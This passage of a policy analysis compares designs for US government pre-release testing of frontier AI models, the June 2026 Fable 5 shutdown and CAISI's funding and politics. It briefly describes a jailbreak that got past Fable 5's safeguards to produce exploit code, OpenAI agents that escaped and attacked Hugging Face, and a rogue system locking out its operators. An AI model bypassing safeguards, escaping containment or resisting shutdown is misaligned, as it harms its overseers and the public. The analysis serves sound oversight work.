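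Mitch and colleagues add the principles that requirements should be proportionate to a company's risk and resources, and that the people affected should have a say and be able to see how the system works. The FRONTIER Act follows the first by distinguishing two sizes of developer. A framework that only the participating companies can read satisfies the second only for those companies.

Based on case studies and interviews, Mitch and colleagues judged that government-enforced standards would achieve the most security and the widest compliance of the approaches they compared, but would also burden industry the most. They rated self-regulation lowest on all three. They do not recommend one approach, and say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous officials think AI is and whether market incentives are enough to control the danger. That is reasonable but awkward for officials, who want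 the tests partly to find out how dangerous AI is.

### One model under four designs

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and gives it to the government the same day, and the testers use all the time allowed. Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor the contract proposal sets a fixed number of days, so the table assumes 30 for both.

| Design | Earliest public release | If the testers are late | Who in government can stop the release |
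|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 1 March if the developer stays out; 31 March if it grants the full 30 days | The developer can go ahead | Nobody |
| Contracts tied to a review | 1 March if the developer will risk its federal business; otherwise 31 March | Depends on the contract rules | Nobody, though officials can refuse to buy |
| OpenAI's blueprint | 31 March | The developer can go ahead on 31 March | Nobody |
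| American AI Security Act | 31 March, or 30 April with the extension | The developer can go ahead when the time runs out | The NSA, until the developer carries out its recommendations |

Under the executive order, 31 March is also the earliest date trusted partners could get the model. A cautious developer would probably give them several weeks with it before its general release. The developer can also start talking to the government while the model is in training, so taking part need not delay the release by a full 30 days.

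The designs differ much more when the result is bad. Suppose the testers report on 30 March that the model can break into well-defended networks, and that the necessary safeguards will take six weeks to build. Under the executive order, the developer could release the model the next day and the public might never learn of the result. Under the contract condition, it could do the same and lose its federal business. Under OpenAI's blueprint, it could release the model but would have to publish the finding and defend its decision. Under the American AI Security Act, it would have to wait until about 11 May.

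An extension would also cause problems. A developer that kept to the pace of 2026 would finish its next model on about 19 April, while the NSA was still reviewing the first one. It might then abandon the older model and submit the newer one, and the NSA would have spent seven weeks reviewing a model nobody would use. The developer might instead combine several improvements into one large release each quarter. The NSA would then do fewer reviews, but each new model would differ more from the last one it had seen.

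### Is the strictest design a licence?

The American AI Security Act comes close to requiring the government's permission for a release, though Gottheimer says his bill "isn't about stopping AI". If the NSA finished on time and recommended a change, the developer would generally have to make it before releasing the model. The NSA would decide what to recommend after seeing the model, so the developer couldn't protect itself by meeting a published standard in advance.

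The best reply is that a licensing office can block a product by doing nothing, whereas under the bill the developer could release its model after at most 60 days if the NSA did not act. This protects developers from indefinite delay, which is what critics of licensing complain about most. The NSA would also have to say what was wrong, which would give the developer something it could fix.

This reply has some merit, but it means the developer is free of the NSA's conditions only when the NSA fails to do its job. If the NSA finished every review within 30 days, it would have the powers of a licensing office; otherwise it would impose a delay without improving any model. Khan objected similarly to OpenAI's blueprint, where the strength of the rule also depended on the tester's capacity. But a quick CAISI would produce a public warning, whereas a quick NSA could hold up the product.

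The reply also depends on a recommendation being a specific fix, such as a filter on certain requests. If the NSA could recommend that a developer not release a model at all, or not release it with open weights, the bill would give the agency an ordinary veto. The Commerce Department's regulations would need to rule this out. They would also need to specify who decides whether a developer has done what the NSA asked. If the NSA decides, and has no deadline, the delays that the 60-day limit was meant to prevent could return.

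Merger law shows how a waiting period can avoid becoming a licence. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. Officials can extend the wait by demanding more information, but to stop the merger they generally have to persuade a court. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer that thought the NSA was wrong would presumably have to start the lawsuit itself. The evidence might be classified, and judges tend to defer to the government on such matters.

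The claim that testing isn't licensing holds for the executive order, the contract condition, OpenAI's blueprint and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's participation rule. The American AI Security Act is better described as a licence, though a government that misses its deadline loses the right to withhold it. The Act is still milder than Anthropic's June 2026 plan, which Khan compares to the FAA's system because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

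Either of two changes would bring the bill into line with what its sponsor says about it. Congress could let a developer go ahead after publishing its reasons for rejecting a recommendation, or it could make the NSA ask a court for an order to stop the release. Both would reduce the risk of an agency blocking a model for poor reasons. But under the first, the NSA could not stop the release of a model it had good reason to fear, and under the second, it could do so only if a judge acted quickly.

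## What should happen when a test finds a danger

Think tanks have written much more about how to get models to testers than about what officials should do after a bad result. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to respond to an apparent danger in a model that customers were already using, which led to a worldwide shutdown.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to organisations in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

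On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it would now need an export licence to let any foreign national use either model, including those inside the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back into use the next day.

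Lutnick feared that users working for China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models for military intelligence, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report based on a copy of his letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. He would not confirm or deny a press report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. The administration also maintains that Anthropic did not respond seriously to the jailbreak concerns.

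Anthropic disputes that the finding was serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, says that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

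Anthropic was right to ask about uplift, but its comparison covers only the outputs in Amazon's report. It doesn't rule out that a more skilled user could have reached more dangerous abilities with the same technique. Anthropic was also defending its main product while preparing to sell shares to the public, so an independent replication would have been very useful.

CAISI's part in the affair is unclear. Kessler implied that its work supported the order, but Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong but the underlying model was too dangerous for anyone to rely on them, or if it changed its mind after more testing. CAISI could have settled this by publishing a short, dated and signed finding.

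Government testers had also seen Fable 5 before its release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. No law required such approval, so any approval was informal, and it protected the company for only three days. Other developers may conclude that cooperating with testers has little benefit.

Some people suspected retaliation because of an earlier dispute. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge in California later found that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But a divided appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and Anthropic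 has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. These rulings make the suspicion about June more reasonable, but they don't prove it, because they concern a different order by a different department.

### The legal dispute

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department sends these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this letter's scope unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

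The main legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why that is doubtful. Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export to that person's country, but only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. Somebody who uses Fable 5 sends questions and gets answers but never sees the model's parameters or code. The department has itself treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release. The order is easier to defend legally for any foreign employees at Anthropic who handle the parameters directly.

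The department's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by training its own on a huge number of the model's answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of this. But software can be reverse-engineered too, and the rules still don't treat giving a program's machine-readable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Lutnick's order also applied to everyone, though the provision he cited on military intelligence covers only a defined set of countries.

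The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority for the order plausible but the facts unclear. He raised the theory that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they helped somebody build a controlled item. That theory fits the order poorly because Lutnick's letter named the models, not any particular answers.

A court might have resolved this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a California company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the order had cut off Legion's developers in Canada, and that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic did not join the suit. Sawicki's (2026) *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo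 Is Lifted* reports that Legion dropped its claims after the department lifted the controls.

So no judge ruled on whether the department can do this, and it can still use the threat of doing it again. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. A developer would be unwise to treat that process as entirely optional. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

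### Rasser's alternative

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives the most detailed think-tank answer to the episode. Martijn Rasser is a vice president at SCSP and a former executive at two AI start-ups. He published the article in his own name, so it does not commit SCSP to its position.

Rasser argues that Congress needs both a credible evaluator and a law that lets officials act on its findings, and that these are separate problems. Without that law, officials have to use tools made for other purposes, as Lutnick did. If they have the legal power but no evaluator, they can impose remedies that no verified finding supports.

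He would therefore turn CAISI into the technical core of an independent agency established by law. The agency would review frontier models for up to 30 days before release, with outside validation and written findings. He expects most of this review to run alongside the developer's own testing and so add little delay. The agency would also check developers' plans for fixing problems, accredit private evaluators, and produce both public and classified risk assessments.

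The agency could begin a 72-hour emergency review of a credible and acute threat. A temporary order could follow, then independent validation, then a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof throughout. An order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and the developer could challenge it in court.

Rasser also wants allied governments to recognise the agency's evaluations, so that developers would not have to repeat them in every country. He would start with the ten governments in CAISI's international measurement network and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. He would then pursue common test standards, with aligned export controls as a distant goal.

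Rasser's proposal goes further than most of the think-tank literature. He calls his review a "mandatory pre-release gate" and accepts that the June executive order was written to avoid this kind of body. If the agency could attach conditions before a launch, the gate would be close to a licence, though it would have a time limit and the government would have to justify each restriction.

His distinction between evaluating and enforcing is about legal powers, and the same agency would make the finding and issue the order. Using one agency is simpler than using two, but it could make developers less open with the testers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that developers are reluctant to give the European Union's AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator. CAISI has had easier access partly because it cannot punish anyone.

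Separating evaluation from enforcement would not have prevented the June shutdown either. According to Kessler, CAISI assessed the risk and the export-control bureau acted on it, so the two roles were already separate. But no one had to publish the finding that the bureau acted on. Rasser's requirement of a written, independently validated determination therefore seems more important than which office holds the enforcement power.

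### The June facts on his ladder

Rasser wants remedies to match the danger, and he describes four levels.

| Finding | Remedy | Fit with the June facts |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring | Fits Anthropic's account |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditional deployment, narrower access, more logging | Fits if the bypass gave help that weaker models could not |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes | Fits if the bypass could reach Fable 5's strongest hacking abilities |
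| An acute national-security threat | An emergency order, classified review, escalation to other agencies | Fits if officials had evidence of imminent use by a foreign military |

On the public evidence, the June finding belongs on the lowest step. A patch also did much to end the episode. Under Rasser's system, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online while Anthropic trained its new filter.

However, the ladder's wording could also support a harsher response. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so it has a high-risk capability, and Anthropic concedes that probably no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Read literally, the third step would always apply to Fable 5. The agency would need a rule for how broad or damaging a bypass must be before it moves a case up the ladder.

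Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The June bypass would score low on the first and probably on the second. It might score high on the other two, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Its total would depend on how much weight each criterion gets. The government should set those weights, because the companies drafting the scale would have their own products judged by it.

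Amazon's report was about Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 was already restricted to vetted partners, which is roughly what the third step would require. Nothing in the public record explains why a flaw in Fable 5's filters meant those partners had to lose a tool they used for defence. If the real worry was foreign access of any kind, the jailbreak was only part of the reason, and patching it would not have been enough.

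The ladder is also poorly suited to the danger Lutnick named. A tester can find out whether a jailbreak works, but judging whether a foreign intelligence service is likely to use it takes intelligence reporting, which the agency would mostly have to accept from others. Under Rasser's demand for unclassified findings, officials would at least have to state which kind of evidence they were relying on.

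### Whether 72 hours is enough

Rasser defends the short deadline by arguing that an emergency review would check one specific claim against tests the agency had already run, rather than evaluate the model from the beginning. He cites CAISI's 40 or more completed evaluations as evidence that this can work. Those evaluations show that CAISI has experience, but not that it can reach a sound judgement in three days.

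The June case supports his argument somewhat better. By the evening of the order, Anthropic had reviewed the demonstration and found that other public models could discover the same vulnerabilities. A government team with the report, the prompts and access to the same models could probably have repeated that work over the weekend.

It would have had more trouble showing that the technique could not do anything worse, just as METR needed more than six days with o1-preview. Long attacks also take time to test. GPT-6 Astra took almost 43 hours to get through AISI's hardest range, so a 72-hour review has time for one such run, although testers can run several copies at once. Three days should be enough to confirm a demonstrated danger, but often not enough to rule out a possible one. The agency should be allowed to report that it doesn't know yet, and the law should specify what happens to the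 model in that case.

A 72-hour emergency review may be too long for a severe threat. Rasser places the temporary order after the review, which would leave a public model running for three days while attackers used the bypass. An immediate hold of a few hours, available only when officials have evidence of an attack under way, would address this delay.

A temporary order under Rasser's rules could also have lasted longer than the actual shutdown. If the review had started when Lutnick sent his letter, it would have ended on the evening of 15 June, but the written determination could have come as late as mid-July. Fable 5 was back by 1 July. The improvement would have been a narrower order and published reasons.

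### Whether an agency would be harder to capture

Critics of statutory testing agencies expect industry to capture them or politicians to misuse them. Rasser replies that the present system is already captured. He says the shutdown began with a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, which officials judged in private. He concludes that any risk of capture in a statutory agency is "strictly less" than in the present system.

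His description of June relies on press reports that the government has not confirmed. He calls Amazon a competitor, which is incomplete because Amazon also sells Claude through its cloud service and belongs to Project Glasswing. But there is no public record, which makes favouritism hard to detect or disprove. RUSI makes the related point that without a common standard, each developer has to bargain with the government alone, and one that has just been blacklisted has little power to refuse.

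Rasser proposes these protections:

- fixed and staggered terms for the agency's leaders
- mandatory unclassified findings
- conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods before officials can move to industry
- several accredited evaluators in competition with one another
- money from Congress instead of fees from industry
- audits by the Government Accountability Office, and an expiry date unless Congress renews the agency

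They are sensible, but they do not establish that the risk must be lower. An ad hoc decision, even a biased one, can be short-lived, as this one was. A captured agency could approve unsafe models for years, and its approval would reassure customers and perhaps help a developer in court. Companies also have more reason to lobby a permanent office. If developers choose their own evaluators, competition could make this worse, because the most lenient evaluator would get the most work.

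The ban on fees still lets companies contribute in kind. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised the government dedicated staff, a significant amount of computing power for testing, and help with evaluation methods. An office short of all three would benefit, but it could come to depend on the companies it judges. The law should therefore limit these contributions too, or at least require the agency to disclose them.

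Political misuse is harder to prevent. Fixed terms protect the agency's leaders only if a president cannot dismiss them early. Rasser's article also does not call for Congress to stop the Commerce Department from restricting models through private letters under export-control law, the method Lutnick used. An administration that disliked the agency's finding could use such a letter to bypass it. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to restrict a hosted model on these grounds. Rasser's claim is too strong as stated, but it would be plausible with that change and published findings.

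### The House shutdown bill

On 23 July, the day Rasser's article appeared, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Yona writes in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident* that it would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). CyberScoop reports that CISA, part of the department, could require developers to build in a way to do this.

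The bill's shutdown power responds to an incident, while Rasser's process starts with a finding about what a model could do. The bill's sponsors had in mind the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Those agents had roamed the internet for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

A compulsory off switch would have changed little in June, because Anthropic switched off two models within hours without one. The government lacked a sound way of deciding whether to ask for a shutdown. A switch would have been more relevant to the July incident, but OpenAI apparently noticed the attack too late to use one.

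A switch can also fail when it is most needed. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against the bill, describes a scenario in which a rogue system has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. A useful switch would have to control something the model can't reach, such as the power supply or the network connection. It would also need strong protection, because anyone who broke into it could shut off the model for every hospital or bank using it.

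The two proposals could be combined. Homeland Security could order an immediate stop during an attack, and the order would lapse unless Rasser's agency confirmed the danger within 72 hours. This would fill the gap at the start of his emergency procedure and put a check on the bill's shutdown power.

Neither approach would do much about a dangerous open-weight model after its release. Rasser's remedies of patches, logging and narrower access, like a shutdown order, depend on the developer still controlling the model. For open-weight models, the government would have to act before release, based on the review, when it has the least evidence of how anyone would misuse them.

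## What a credible testing office would cost, and who controls it

Pre-release reviews, emergency findings and published results would all add work for CAISI, which has about $15 million a year. In May 2026 IFP estimated what CAISI would need for its existing tasks. It took the tasks in the AI Action Plan and in Commerce Secretary Lutnick's announcement of the office, estimated the staff for each, and compared the result with peer organisations such as AISI. It estimated that a "limited" office would need $26 million a year, and an "equipped" one that could do every task would need $84 million.

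Part of the $15 million is borrowed. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. The other $5 million came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology and lent CAISI $10 million spread over two years. The $10 million from Congress was also a maximum. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the spending law, which set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

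### How IFP reaches $84 million

IFP divides the equipped office's work into four workstreams:

- $3.5 million to bring frontier AI expertise into government, through hiring, hackathons and work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency
- $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million to run the evaluations and follow AI progress at home and abroad
- $10.2 million to share findings, represent the United States in international standards bodies and coordinate with industry

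These come to $52.0 million for the staff who do that work alone. IFP then adds leadership, operations, briefing and other support staff, at one for every six to ten technical employees. It adds 10 per cent for other overhead, then a further 10 per cent of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. At those rates, the total would be between $74 million and $79 million. IFP gives a total of "up to" $84 million, so it probably allowed for more support staff than its ratios imply.

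The total depends mostly on how many people CAISI hires and what each one costs. IFP assumes $350,000 per technical employee. It starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover overhead. At this rate, the budget for the four workstreams covers about 150 people. Everything else in the budget is a percentage of staff costs, so if the cost per employee is 10 per cent too low, the total is also 10 per cent too low.

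IFP's flat salary is probably too low for the people who would be hardest to hire, and IFP acknowledges that it is too low for senior technical staff and too high for administrators. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government pay, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. NIST can pay some senior scientists above the usual cap, but it can't match the companies' salaries. If CAISI had to pay half of its staff twice IFP's salary, with other costs per person unchanged, the equipped office would need about $107 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that the office should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director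 tells lawmakers*.

IFP's assumption that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates" looks weaker. On that assumption, CAISI could move the engineers who built them to other work. But models recently caught up with most of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks in about a year, and they solved the Zero Energy range sooner than AISI had predicted. CAISI will probably have to keep most of its engineers building new tests.

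Computing is a smaller worry. At IFP's rate, the equipped office would have $5 million to $6 million a year for computing. A successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so the budget would pay for tens of thousands of similar runs. It would cover much less testing if CAISI had to host companies' models on its own machines.

The limited office could still test new American and foreign models for hacking ability, hidden backdoors, Chinese propaganda and the ability to help with CBRN weapons. It could not work with DARPA, run hackathons, add AI incidents to industry's response standards, or do much to protect AI companies from theft. It would also have little capacity to tell intelligence agencies what to look for in foreign AI projects, or to help set up a centre where banks and utilities could share warnings of AI-enabled attacks.

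Most of those losses fall outside dangerous-capability evaluation, so the case for testing does not by itself justify all of the extra $58 million. But the limited office would also run fewer tests, and run them less often. This is a serious weakness because a model's score depends heavily on how long the tester spends trying to draw out its best performance.

Neither budget was designed for mandatory testing. IFP estimated the cost of the Action Plan before OpenAI and members of Congress proposed mandatory reviews, and it expected the Energy and Homeland Security departments to share the work on CBRN tests. CAISI would probably need more than $84 million if it had to review about 37 models a year and finish each review within 30 days. IFP calls $84 million an "exceptional return on investment" and compares it to the price of one F-35 fighter. The comparison shows that the country can afford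 the office, but IFP does not estimate how much harm the tests would prevent.

### Two larger designs

The Federation of American Scientists has published two more ambitious plans. CAISI+ would expand the existing office, while the National AI Laboratory would be a new research centre working for the Commerce Department.

| Design | Yearly cost | Set-up cost |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | Already running |
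| IFP's limited office | $26 million | None given |
| IFP's equipped office | $84 million | None given |
| CAISI+ | $67–155 million | $155–275 million |
| National AI Laboratory, small version | A few tens of millions | None given |
| National AI Laboratory, full version | About $130 million, going by a similar centre | None given |

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a mid-2025 Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, proposed CAISI+. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also promoted it. Its running costs are close to IFP's. The big difference is the set-up cost, much of which would presumably go on a highly secure computing facility.

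Some evaluations require a model's parameters, so the tester has to host the model and becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal it. Tests about nuclear weapons also put secret data on the same machines. The memo therefore proposes a facility with no connection to outside networks, secure enough to withstand attacks by foreign states. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. Securing the facility would be harder, because according to the memo no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough. CAISI+ would have to pay for new research before building, which makes the set-up estimate very uncertain.

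Events in the summer of 2026 gave another reason for such a facility, which could help contain agents that try to escape from a hacking test. The memo suggests borrowing classified computing from the Energy Department's laboratories until the facility exists. Borrowing seems the better first step, because it would show how often testers need a model's parameters.

CAISI+ would also have special powers to hire 80 to 150 technical staff outside the normal civil-service process. Its director would become the president's principal adviser on AI risks. In a crisis, the director could call emergency meetings of senior national-security officials and contribute to the President's Daily Brief, the daily intelligence summary. These powers would have given CAISI a formal role in the June 2026 shutdown, though nobody would have had to follow its advice.

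The proposed National AI Laboratory could recruit without federal pay limits because it would be a federally funded research centre, which an outside organisation runs under a long-term government contract. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory works this way. The new laboratory would research AI measurement and security, evaluate models and advise on export controls, and CAISI would help oversee it. Recent centres of this kind have taken about 18 months to set up after the first announcement.

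The $130 million for the full version is the budget of the Software Engineering Institute, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University with about 700 staff. That is roughly $186,000 per person, about half of IFP's figure. A laboratory that competes with AI companies for researchers would have to spend much more per person. At IFP's rate, $130 million would support about 370 people, before paying for contracts and computing.

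### How far behind Britain the United States is

The CAISI+ memo puts CAISI's budget at roughly one-tenth of AISI's. It compares CAISI's $10 million a year with AISI's initial funding of £100 million, or about $125 million. But the initial funding may have covered more than one year, so the memo may exaggerate the gap.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer includes the loan in its $15 million figure for CAISI, which puts AISI's budget at just under $90 million a year. Without the loan, AISI would have almost nine times CAISI's funding.

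IFP's comparison shows a much larger gap. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year, about 57 times CAISI's funding, if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. Unlike the other comparisons, this one adjusts for the size of the two governments. But it is hard to reconcile with Transformer's figure. Together, the two imply that the US federal budget is more than nine times Britain's, when federal spending is closer to four times total British public spending. IFP may have used a narrower measure of the British budget or a higher figure for AISI.

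Transformer's comparison is the most useful for setting a budget, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. IFP's equipped office would roughly match AISI by that measure.

### What Congress has provided

According to IFP, the White House asked for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, which is close to the limited budget. NIST (2026) presented the request as part of a $17.0 million increase for AI, but the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved in May, on a party-line vote, would cut them slightly further, to $725.4 million. IFP had suggested that NIST's leaders could find money for CAISI in the account that funds these programmes, but they would now be taking it from laboratories already facing cuts.

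None of this is law yet. Congress had passed no regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. A stopgap funds the government until 11 December 2026, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), which cites the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST, but it accompanies a proposal the Senate has not passed.

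CAISI may have less money now than when IFP wrote, because the stopgap implies about $10 million a year and the loan was for fiscal 2025 and 2026. Another loan is unlikely to replace it. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that both chambers' bills would give the whole Technology Modernization Fund $5 million, and that its managers now prefer borrowers to repay in full.

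A separate House bill would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, told Kratsios he thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million, and Kratsios agreed that it could use more resources. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has also called for more funding. Transformer attributes the $20 million to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, so the figure is a poor measure of what the bill's supporters think CAISI needs.

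### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. The White House pushed him out three days after he started, according to a Washington Post report that longform.social quotes. The Post's unnamed sources said that officials were concerned about his work for Anthropic, which was fighting with the administration, and that some senior White House figures had not known about his selection.

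The Commerce Department gave a blander account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction. That doesn't explain why it would replace somebody it had just hired, so the Post's account is more convincing, although its sources were anonymous. Fall lasted only three months. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed his resignation in July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

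A rule against hiring from AI companies would protect CAISI from some conflicts of interest, but it would also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. If the White House objects to one company, candidates from that company can't know whether they would keep the job, and higher pay would not remove that risk.

### The instruction to stop publishing

The best source for the June instruction is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. According to people familiar with the matter, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the June executive order. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. White House officials had already told it to take down the announcement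 of its May testing agreements. In the statement the Journal printed, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and did not deny the instruction.

The office was still not publishing its research in November, which supports this account. The pause was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order, and the White House had finalised the testing framework in August. The pause may not have been total, because CAISI did publish its assessment of GLM-5.2.

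In a June letter, Republican senator Ted Budd defended CAISI's public research and argued that more of it would help American developers and test designers (Budd, 2026). He copied the letter to Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff. Cairncross left office in November, and accounts differed on whether he had resigned or been fired (Hanson, 2026, *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*).

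Outsiders have had to use public-records law to learn about the testing framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the documents and sued, and the government released 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026) called the disclosure "very" partial in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. IAPS lists an exemption from public-records law for sensitive commercial information among the first steps towards CAISI+. Developers would share more if they knew their trade secrets were safe. But a broad exemption would make it easier to hide a poor test, so the exemption should cover the companies' secrets and leave CAISI's methods and error rates open to requests.

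### Influence over decisions

Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's models in June and to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Fall was reportedly briefed on what Anthropic's model could do, and his office seems to have tested it days before the shutdown, but the results appear to have had little effect. In testimony to Congress, Kessler gave a different impression of CAISI's role. Both accounts could be right if CAISI supplied an assessment and others decided how much weight to give it.

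Other reporting supports the view that influence lay outside CAISI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named Bessent, Cairncross, then-chief of staff Susie Wiles and economic adviser Ryan Baasch among the people shaping AI policy. CAISI was also missing from the list of agencies behind Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*.

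Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI but none found by CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found nothing but is far from proving it, because developers choose what to publish and some of CAISI's findings may be classified. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in 2025 showed that it could find such flaws, so its absence from the later reports may be due to secrecy as much as to a shortage of staff.

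### Whether money would help

More money would pay for engineers, computing and more frequent tests. It might also bring some influence, because officials are more likely to consult an office that can answer their questions quickly. Britain's AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it gives its findings to regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

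But lack of money did not cause Burns's removal or the halt to publication. The White House could do the same to an office with $84 million, and might have more reason to, because a better-funded office would produce more findings that mattered to companies and ministers. Under the British arrangement, an adviser close to the prime minister gets a hearing but may find it harder to publish something that embarrasses the government.

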